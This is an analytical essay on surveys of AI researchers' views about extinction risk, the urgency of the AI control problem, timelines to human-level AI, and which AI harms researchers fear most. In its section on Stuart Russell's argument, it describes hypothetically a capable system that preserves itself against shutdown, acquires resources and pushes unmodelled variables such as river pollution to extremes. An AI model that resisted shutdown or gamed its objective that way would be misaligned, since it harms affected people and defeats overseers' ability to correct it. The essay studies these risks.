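Two other surveys from these years gave lower figures. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. At least half of the respondents therefore answered 2% or less, so the finding that most researchers give catastrophe at least a 5% chance did not hold in that survey.

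Zhang's team drew on the same conferences as the 2016 and 2022 surveys but changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. The new wording seems a more likely cause of the difference than real changes of opinion, which would require researchers to have become less worried by 2019 and then more worried again by 2022. The gap in opinion may also be smaller than the medians suggest, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 10%, and a median can drop from 5% to 2% when fairly few of them choose the next number down.

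In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish in computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 6,323 researchers in this group, 327 responded. They were asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% agreed while 64% disagreed.

This item set a lower bar than extinction, because nuclear war might leave many survivors. That might be expected to raise agreement, but respondents could only agree or disagree, and each had to decide how probable something must be to count as "plausible". Someone who put the chance at 3% could reasonably have disagreed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% gave extinction or disempowerment within 100 years a chance of 10% or more. If language researchers held similar views and took "plausible" to mean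 roughly "at least one in ten", one would expect about 36% to agree. The item also covered only decisions made by machines, not people using AI to do harm.

### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, who also objected to the assumption that HLMI will exist, told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat, and almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He had a point about alarming conclusions, since a newspaper could have reported even a median of 1% as scientists seeing a one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction. Tim van Erven complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

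Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She also noted that she had written an article on counter-arguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

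The results can be used to partly test the objections. Respondents were told to assume HLMI only in the general question, and its mean in 2023 was lower than those of the direct questions, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the answers. Leaving out a mechanism did not obviously inflate them either, because the version that names one, loss of human control, drew the highest answers. But all four questions mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affects the answers. In an open question, the UCL team asked researchers about their greatest worry without suggesting a particular danger, but it did not ask for a probability.

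Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and this criticism is harder to answer. Respondents did not have to give reasons for their numbers. In the introduction to the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts estimated that the survey would take about 15 minutes and asked people for their "current best guesses". Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. The answers are good evidence of what researchers say when asked, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

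### Could 5% mean one in a million?

People who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. When respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", their estimates were almost a million times lower.

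If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% median would tell us almost nothing about how large they think the risk is. AI Impacts doubts that they would. A respondent who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. As far as Grace knew, the effect had also appeared in only one study, and respondents who had thought more about the subject did not give lower numbers.

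These replies make it unlikely that most respondents entered the wrong number, but they don't show that researchers hold a stable estimate. The graduates who gave the higher answers presumably meant them too, yet they would have given very different figures if they had seen a list of rare events and a different answer format. It isn't clear which wording is better, because the lightning example may remind people how small a probability can be, or it may just pull their answers down towards it. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training could protect AI researchers from such large swings, which is reasonable but needs testing.

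Grace and colleagues' own survey shows that training does not completely protect researchers from the effects of question wording. In 2023, as in 2016, the two forms of the timing question produced different dates. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that when seemingly unimportant changes in wording shift the answers this much, even the average answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide.

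Karger's team also collected forecasts from specialists in 2022. Their AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The AI experts' figure is close to the AI Impacts median, although it covers only extinction and a shorter period. The similarity is some evidence that AI specialists who write 5% don't mean one in a million, but it doesn't show whether they or the superforecasters are right.

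### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but writers in 2025 and 2026 kept citing the 2023 figures. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions. A wish to slow down also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because someone might want slower progress out of concern about unemployment or cyberattacks.

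*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the attendees' median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The attendees had chosen to come, answered in ranges instead of exact numbers, and saw a slightly altered question more than two years later, so the gap doesn't show a change in expert opinion.

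In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered the views of a leading researcher at the AI company, whose colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the time frame as the next ten years. That is a much stronger claim than the median response in 2023, which was 5% for extinction or disempowerment over a whole century. But it is one person's estimate, and it attracted attention partly because it was so high.

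Lists of prominent people's estimates also can't show how common each opinion is, because they include only people who have spoken in public. They do show that experts with similar backgrounds can disagree widely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun jointly won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's estimate of the risk as 10–20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%, which makes Bengio's estimate more than 2,000 times LeCun's.

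## How urgent do they think the control problem is?

Researchers can judge whether a problem is worth working on without settling the odds of a catastrophe, on which Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun differ widely. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts showed researchers Stuart Russell's argument about the control problem and asked how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on today, and how hard it was. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem at least "very important", but only 31% thought work on it was more valuable than work on other problems.

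### Russell's argument

Russell published the argument in 2014 on the website Edge. He was worried about machines becoming very good at making decisions, not about them becoming conscious. A "good" decision here means only one that scores highly on the measure the machine is maximising. The summary AI Impacts gave respondents contains two claims. The first is that this measure may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it complete its task.

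Russell explains mathematically why a badly chosen objective causes trouble. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

Suppose a system runs a chemical plant on $100 a day. It can spend each dollar either on production, which yields one kilogram of product, or on filters that keep waste out of a river. Its designers tell it to maximise output, so its objective depends only on production spending. Spending $5 on filters would cut output from 100 kilograms to 95, so the system spends nothing on them and all the waste goes into the river. It does this without malice, because the designers left clean water out of the objective.

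A weak system might never discover that it could save money on filters, but a very capable one would find that saving and many others its designers had not thought of. A flaw in the objective therefore does more damage as the system improves. Russell's claim about staying in operation suggests why the designers might struggle to correct the flaw later. A controller makes no product while it is switched off, so a capable enough system would have a reason to prevent that, even if it had no fear of death. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," and compares the situation to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

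A respondent could accept one of Russell's claims and reject the other. Many engineers have seen a program score well on a test without doing what they wanted, so they readily accept that objectives can be wrong. The claim that AI systems would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources is more contentious, and the 2023 respondents thought power-seeking was the least likely trait in future systems. AI Impacts asked about the argument as a whole, so the answers don't show which part people found important.

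For the same reason, treating the answers as acceptance or rejection of the argument is risky. The blog Slate Star Codex wrote of the 2016 results that 70% of AI experts agreed with the basic case that poorly aligned AI poses a risk. Those respondents had said that the problem described in the argument was at least moderately important. Someone who expected badly specified objectives to cause expensive accidents, and nothing worse, could have given the same answer.

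### Important, hard, and about as valuable as other work

The question about value comes closest to measuring whether respondents think the control problem is urgent, because it is about the present and requires a comparison. The 2016 figures below come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2022 figures from AI Impacts. The 2023 figures, from 1,321 respondents, come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong forum post that reproduces the results.

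| Value of working on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |

In 2016, researchers who thought work on the control problem was less valuable than work on other problems outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one. By 2023, the two groups were almost equal, at 30% and 31%. The median answer moved from "less valuable" in 2016 to "as valuable" in 2022 and was the same in 2023. Grace and colleagues correctly write that participants did not generally consider work on this problem more valuable today than work on others, but participants did not generally consider it less valuable either.

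These figures also imply that most AI researchers did not consider control the most urgent problem in AI, which is the comparison they are best placed to make. Anyone who considered it the most urgent should have chosen one of the top two answers, so the share can't have been much above 31% in 2023. It was probably far lower, because a researcher who ranked control twentieth out of a hundred problems could also have chosen "more valuable". Even the 9% who chose "much more valuable" may include people who would have put another problem first.

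Respondents who answered "as valuable" may have rated the control problem more highly than the phrase suggests. AI Impacts did not specify whether "other problems in AI" meant the average problem, the best one, or the one the respondent worked on. People who choose their own research topics presumably think them worthwhile, and few of these researchers worked on safety. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report that 15% of the respondents to their 2019 survey called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, an option meant for people who had worked on it. If most respondents compared the control problem with their own specialism, the 70% who rated it at least as valuable are a notable share.

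Opinions about importance and difficulty also shifted most between 2016 and 2022. The share who called the problem "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field" rose from 39% to 58%, then slipped to 54% in 2023. That year, 41% chose "very important" and 13% chose "among the most important problems," down from 21% in 2022. The share who thought the problem harder than others in AI rose from 33% to 57% and stayed there in 2023. Most of this change came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT's success.

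### Why call a problem very important but not more valuable to work on?

In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem at least very important, and 31% called work on it more valuable than other work. At least 23% must therefore have rated the problem that highly without calling work on it more valuable. In both 2016 and 2022, this minimum was about 31%. Slate Star Codex called it surprising that so few of the 2016 respondents put the problem among the most important in the field, and suggested that their answers about the value of working on it at the time might help explain this.

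Researchers may have given this pair of ratings because they thought the problem could wait. A researcher in 2016 might reasonably have felt that nobody could do much about a machine that was still decades away and might work on unknown principles. But AI Impacts did not ask respondents to explain their answers, and the respondents may have had other reasons.

For example, a respondent might have thought that most problems in AI were very important. Respondents rated importance on a fixed scale, so any number of problems could get a high rating. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage thirteen AI issues carefully over the next ten years. On a scale from 0 to 3, almost all the issues averaged about 2.5, halfway between "somewhat important" and "very important". If AI Impacts' respondents gave similarly high ratings, many of them could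 have called the control problem very important and still ranked it in the middle among AI problems.

The difficulty of the problem is another possible reason, though it could either raise or lower the value of work on it. A problem that takes longer to solve needs an earlier start. But a year of work on a very hard problem may achieve almost nothing, and a researcher might do more good by spending that year elsewhere. A respondent who believed both could have given any of the five answers about value.

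### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts found much broader support when it asked about safety research in general. Asked how much society should prioritise this research compared with now, 49% of respondents answered "more" or "much more" in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share who answered "much more" rose from 14% to 33% and then 34%. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise from 49% to 69% is about four times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it well.

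The definition of AI safety research was very broad. It covered any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not mainly at making them more capable. Respondents saw four examples:

- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification
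- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

Only one of the four examples mentions existential risk. A researcher who wanted banks to be able to explain their automated loan decisions could have answered "much more" while regarding superintelligence as a fantasy. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. Perhaps respondents already took the term to include work on bias, or perhaps they paid little attention to the examples.

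The question also let respondents call for more safety research without saying what should get less money as a result. A person who wanted safety's share of AI research to grow from 2% to 3% would have given the same answer as one who wanted it to reach 20%. The 70% reaches the level that Grace and colleagues call broad agreement, but respondents agreed only that society did too little to reduce the risks of AI, which is a much weaker claim than that the control problem should come first.

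Opinion had probably shifted by 2019. In a survey that year, Zhang and colleagues found that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it did. But they had rewritten the definition of AI safety to cover efforts to make AI robust and trustworthy, and to have it do what its operators intend. They sensibly warned that the new definition might account for some of the rise since 2016, since few engineers would object to robustness. When AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition in 2022, it got almost the same result, so the rise did not depend on the new wording. It is still possible that the new definition raised the 2019 figure and that opinion shifted later.

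Zhang's team also asked about "value alignment", which it defined as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Researchers rated this issue significantly less important than the American public did.

### When do researchers expect such machines?

Whether work on the control problem can wait depends partly on when very capable machines will arrive. To forecast this, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance in 8 years, a 50% chance in 25 and a 90% chance in 60. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year the average curve reaches a given probability.

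For most respondents the question was about HLMI, which AI Impacts defined in terms of tasks. The rest estimated when there would be "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
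| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, the forecast date for machines doing all jobs was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was wider in the two earlier surveys. Some 2016 respondents estimated the chance of each event within twenty years, and AI Impacts reported medians of 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs.

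Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. One is that only the people who forecast HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This might explain part of the gap, but respondents would have had to expect an extraordinary amount of disruption for it to explain all 69 years.

The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when particular jobs would be automated, including one that they had to name themselves as likely to be among the last. A person who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to base their forecast for the whole economy on it. "Every task" is more abstract and brings no particular obstacle to mind. In 2023, the jobs that people named were most often computer and mathematical occupations,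 so many of these computer scientists expected work like their own to be among the last automated.

AI Impacts also made a rougher estimate without asking respondents to imagine a machine that can do everything. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had come towards human-level performance in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. This is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the one for occupations, but it only weakly supports the HLMI forecast because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

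The gap between the two dates greatly affects how urgent the control problem is. Suppose that solving it would take thirty years and that the solution has to be ready when machines can do all human work. The research should have begun in 2017 if that happens in 2047, but it can wait until 2086 if that happens in 2116. Both dates come from the same survey, which randomly assigned each person one of two questions.

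### Does timing explain the change in priorities?

Changes in researchers' forecasts do not seem to be the main reason their views on urgency changed. Between 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast for HLMI moved by only one year, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 mostly because time had passed. Over the same period, the share who thought work on control more valuable than other work rose by 19 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by another 14 years, but that share rose by only four points. However, the share who thought the work less valuable fell by ten points, so the shorter wait may have had some effect.

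This is only a rough test, because opinions may take more than a year to catch up with forecasts, and averages can hide how individuals responded. A better test would check whether the people in a single survey who expected HLMI soonest also placed the highest value on working on control, but Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most researchers gave the control problem low priority only because HLMI seemed far away.

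### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members and the wider community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would produce AGI.

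The question behind the 76% figure was about a method, so the answers don't show that respondents thought AGI was a long way off or that the control problem could wait. A respondent could have expected one new idea, added to existing systems, to produce AGI within five years. Russell, who contributed to the report, has worried about the control problem for years. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% of respondents also preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. This fits the wide support for safety research in the AI Impacts surveys, but neither result shows which risks respondents think matter.

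In April and May 2026, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters gave dates for AGI. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

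The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, and the experts gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. The dates would be later without that assumption. Someone who held the median expert views, including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, would reach an overall 50% chance only in the late 2050s.

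This is later than the 2047 forecast from AI Impacts in 2023, even though HLMI must also do physical work and be cheaper than human workers. But the two groups were different, and so were the methods of combining their answers. The 2026 panel also had to predict when most of its members would agree that AGI had arrived, which might happen later than the arrival itself.

The panel's short-term forecasts can be checked sooner. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected the best system to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, less than twenty minutes short of the forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

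Some specialists have changed their AGI forecasts more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals, because a group's average can shift simply because different people take part. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, three researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures, all moved their expected dates for AGI later. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. If their sense of urgency depended entirely on these dates, it would have fallen and then risen within about a year.

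### The mathematics forecast

In 2023 AI Impacts added a new milestone in mathematics. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, a machine would have to solve one "without more input from humans". The list could include problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. AI Impacts reports that respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel by about 2030. Grace and colleagues put the mathematical milestone 20 years after that, which puts it around 2050, slightly later than HLMI.

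In November 2026, three years after the survey, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The survey's milestone ruled out further human help, so how closely the proof matches it depends on how much people guided the work. But the respondents were badly wrong to think such a feat was about as distant as a machine that could do every human task. An early sign came in July 2024, nine months after the survey, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

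A 50% forecast for 2050 leaves some chance of an earlier date, so one early result does not prove that the respondents reasoned badly. They may have overestimated how hard mathematics is for machines compared with other work. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can try millions of approaches and learn which ones succeed, but a business strategy or a surgical technique is much harder to check. If that was their mistake, machines might solve great mathematical problems long before they can do every human task, and the HLMI forecast could still be about right. Or perhaps they underestimated progress in AI generally, and HLMI is much closer than 2047.

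Past forecasts give some support to the first explanation. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee within about six years. In 2023, researchers thought this was still in the future, though more likely than not within ten years. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Researchers have therefore made errors in both directions, so it would be a mistake to correct all their forecasts by the same number of years.

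### What happens to old judgements of urgency?

The most recent of these three surveys was conducted in October 2023, so "today" in its question about value refers to that date. Of its respondents, 30% thought work on the control problem less valuable than other work. Those who thought very capable machines were too far off to study have since lost much of that reason, but those who thought that nobody knew how to make progress on the problem, or that another problem mattered more, do not need to change their answer because of a proof in number theory.

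An earlier arrival could also make some safety research less valuable. A theoretical programme that needs twenty years is of little use if the machines arrive in five, while work on the systems that companies already run becomes more attractive. If AI can prove famous theorems, some researchers may also prefer to let it do part of the safety research later. So people who answered "as valuable" in 2023 would not necessarily all answer "more valuable" now.

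People may not revise their views quickly either. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Both rounds came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

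Researcher B, from the invented example of the two researchers who agreed on a 5% chance of extinction, shows how much can depend on a person's reasons. B thought that waiting would lose only 10% of a control programme's benefit, and calculated that starting now would save 4,000 expected lives, against 100,000 for a health programme. Suppose B now expects powerful machines soon and raises the 10% to 50%. The control programme would then save 20,000 expected lives, still far fewer than the health programme. But B also thought the control programme would remove only 0.01% of the risk, because most of the useful work would fall to people who could study the real machines. If B decides that today's systems are similar enough to those machines to be worth studying, the 0.01% should rise too, and if it rises above 0.05%, B should choose the control programme.

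## What worries AI researchers most?

When AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction and about Russell's argument, they didn't have to say whether another danger was worse. Three surveys between 2023 and 2025 can be used to compare worry about uncontrollable AI with worry about AI's other harms. The UCL team asked researchers to name one worry in their own words, AI Impacts had them rate eleven scenarios, and another team had specialists in AI risk choose up to three dangers from a list of 24. Uncontrollable AI did not come first in any of them, but how far behind it came depended heavily on the method.

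### One worry, in the researcher's own words

For the UCL survey, O’Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted on arXiv, an online archive, between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. In June 2024 the team invited a random sample of 99,516 of them, without offering payment. The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 responses were usable. The pool was broader than AI Impacts' pool of authors at leading AI venues because it included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 people said theirs did not involve AI at all.

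The team objected to AI Impacts asking researchers for probabilities. It thought this treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and gave them no chance to describe risks in other terms. The team's own survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

To turn the 3,718 written answers into percentages, the team tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and did the work by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories, or codes. After discussion the team settled on 51, including one for answers that fitted nowhere else, and gave each answer up to three codes. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes, but argues that people who knew the debates could notice distinctions that software would miss.

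The table shows the seven most common codes, followed by the five that come closest to the subject of superintelligence.

| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
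| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures | 5.2% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
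| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, with about 126 answers. The percentages in the list add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes. Some people presumably named more than one worry, although the question asked for one, and some single worries, such as a criminal's use of fake videos, fitted two codes. The 3.4% is therefore the share of answers that mentioned existential risk, whether or not they mentioned anything else.

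### Does the 3% depend on how the answers were sorted?

O'Donovan and colleagues drew some fine distinctions when they coded the answers. Their example of existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", and their example of disempowerment is a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. They coded a third answer, that AGI was approaching but "we are not ready in terms of safety", as safety. AI Impacts would have counted the first two answers together, because its direct questions asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

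The five codes at the bottom of the table add up to 12.0%, about three and a half times the headline figure. The share of answers with at least one of these codes can't be higher than that, but it could be lower, because an answer with two of the codes counts twice in the sum. It could be as low as 4.0%, the share for the largest code, if every answer in the group had that code. The true share is probably near the top of this range, because four other codes (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) overlapped only a little. They add up to 26.8%, and the team reports that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. If the five codes overlapped to the same degree, about 11% of answers would have had at least one.

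Some of those answers had little to do with superintelligence. The example quoted for alignment and control is about using AI for "increasingly high-stakes decisions" without knowing that it is aligned with our interests, which could describe a hospital or a bank today. The example for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI," doesn't obviously express a worry. Some fears of human extinction may have been coded under other categories. For example, a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a deadly virus would probably have been coded as malicious use. But at least one person in that category wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself," and blamed the people who deploy much less capable systems.

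Most of the other categories can be enlarged in the same way, so enlarging only one would be unfair. The next table sorts 28 of the codes into seven groups. Each group's figure is the sum of its codes' shares, so it is the largest share the group could have.

| Group | Codes included | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Bad or careless use | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Faults in the systems | Bias, performance, black box, security | 13.5% |
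| Ownership and inequality | Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven, tech companies | 13.0% |
| Misunderstanding of AI | Public understanding, hype, expert understanding, anthropomorphisation | 12.6% |
| False or worthless content | Misinformation, manipulation, slop, indistinguishability | 12.5% |
| Advanced AI and loss of control | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |
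| Work and skills | Impact on jobs, deskilling, creativity | 10.4% |

The same answers produce different rankings depending on how the codes are grouped. In this arrangement, advanced AI and loss of control comes sixth out of seven, but it is only 1.5 percentage points behind the group in second place, and the overlaps could easily change the order. Combining the five codes about advanced AI and leaving all the others separate could probably put it first, just ahead of malicious use at 10.6%. The UCL team left every code separate and ranked existential risk sixteenth.

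Bad or careless use is by far the most common worry, but the category is vague. Karanam notes that few respondents said what kind of use they had in mind or who would be responsible. The printed example of misuse describes AI as "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Because the category covers careless doctors, fraudsters and armies, it will naturally include more answers than one limited to a single kind of catastrophe.

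None of these groups comes close to a majority. Even if we combined all the answers about false content, fraud and job losses with those about bad or careless use, the total would be at most 47.3%, and the combined group would cover several different problems. If agreement means that more than half of respondents choose the same problem, researchers did not agree on a greatest worry.

At least 88% of the answers had none of the five codes about advanced AI, so the UCL survey is good evidence against the idea that fear of superintelligence dominates the field. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence, but people's greatest worries can't establish that. About half of the same respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and someone who expects machines to match people at everything can still worry most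 about jobs.

### Eleven scenarios to rate

AI Impacts used a closed question in its 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The possible answers were none, a little, substantial and extreme. In order of how many people chose "extreme", the scenarios were:

1. AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes.
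2. AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion.
3. Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations.
4. AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately.
5. AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.
6. Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse.
7. A powerful AI system whose goals were not set right causes a catastrophe.
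8. People spend less time with other people because they are interacting with AI.
9. Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless.
10. Powerful AI systems with the wrong goals leave people with a smaller part in decisions.
11. Near-full automation of labour makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives.

Among respondents, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The next highest shares were 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% each for dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers, and 71% for inequality. Dangerous groups therefore rank joint third when "substantial" and "extreme" answers are combined, compared with fifth when only "extreme" answers are counted. Every scenario on the list, including the two about AI with the wrong goals, received one of these ratings from more than 30% of respondents. Those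 two scenarios were outside the top five by combined share, so neither can have exceeded 71%.

These percentages are much higher than UCL's because respondents could give as many high ratings as they liked. The five highest add up to 382%, so the average respondent thought nearly four of those five scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. The ratings show which dangers researchers take seriously, but they are less useful for finding out which one a researcher would deal with first, because a person who marked all eleven scenarios "extreme" would have expressed no preference.

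Timing probably lowered the ranking of the scenarios about wrong goals. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, but the respondents' combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of HLMI until 2047, and superintelligence might take years longer. The question covered the thirty years to 2053, so a respondent could have thought superintelligence extremely dangerous and still expected most of the danger to come later. UCL's question had no time limit, so timing does not explain the low figure there.

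Of the two scenarios about wrong goals, a catastrophe ranked seventh and AI gradually taking over human decisions ranked tenth, below people spending too much time with chatbots. Perhaps respondents thought a reduced human role was less likely than a catastrophe, or less bad, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

### Three dangers out of twenty-four

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 272 people from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, a panel answers a survey in several rounds, and members may revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. This one had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the panel's ratings alongside written comments. On AI that pursues its own goals, for example, some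 commenters thought a disaster was possible, while others thought current systems could not have goals of their own.

Panelists needed at least two years of relevant professional experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so they did not represent AI researchers in general. They included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as technical researchers. One might expect people who study the dangers of AI for a living to be the most likely to agree that uncontrollable AI was the greatest danger.

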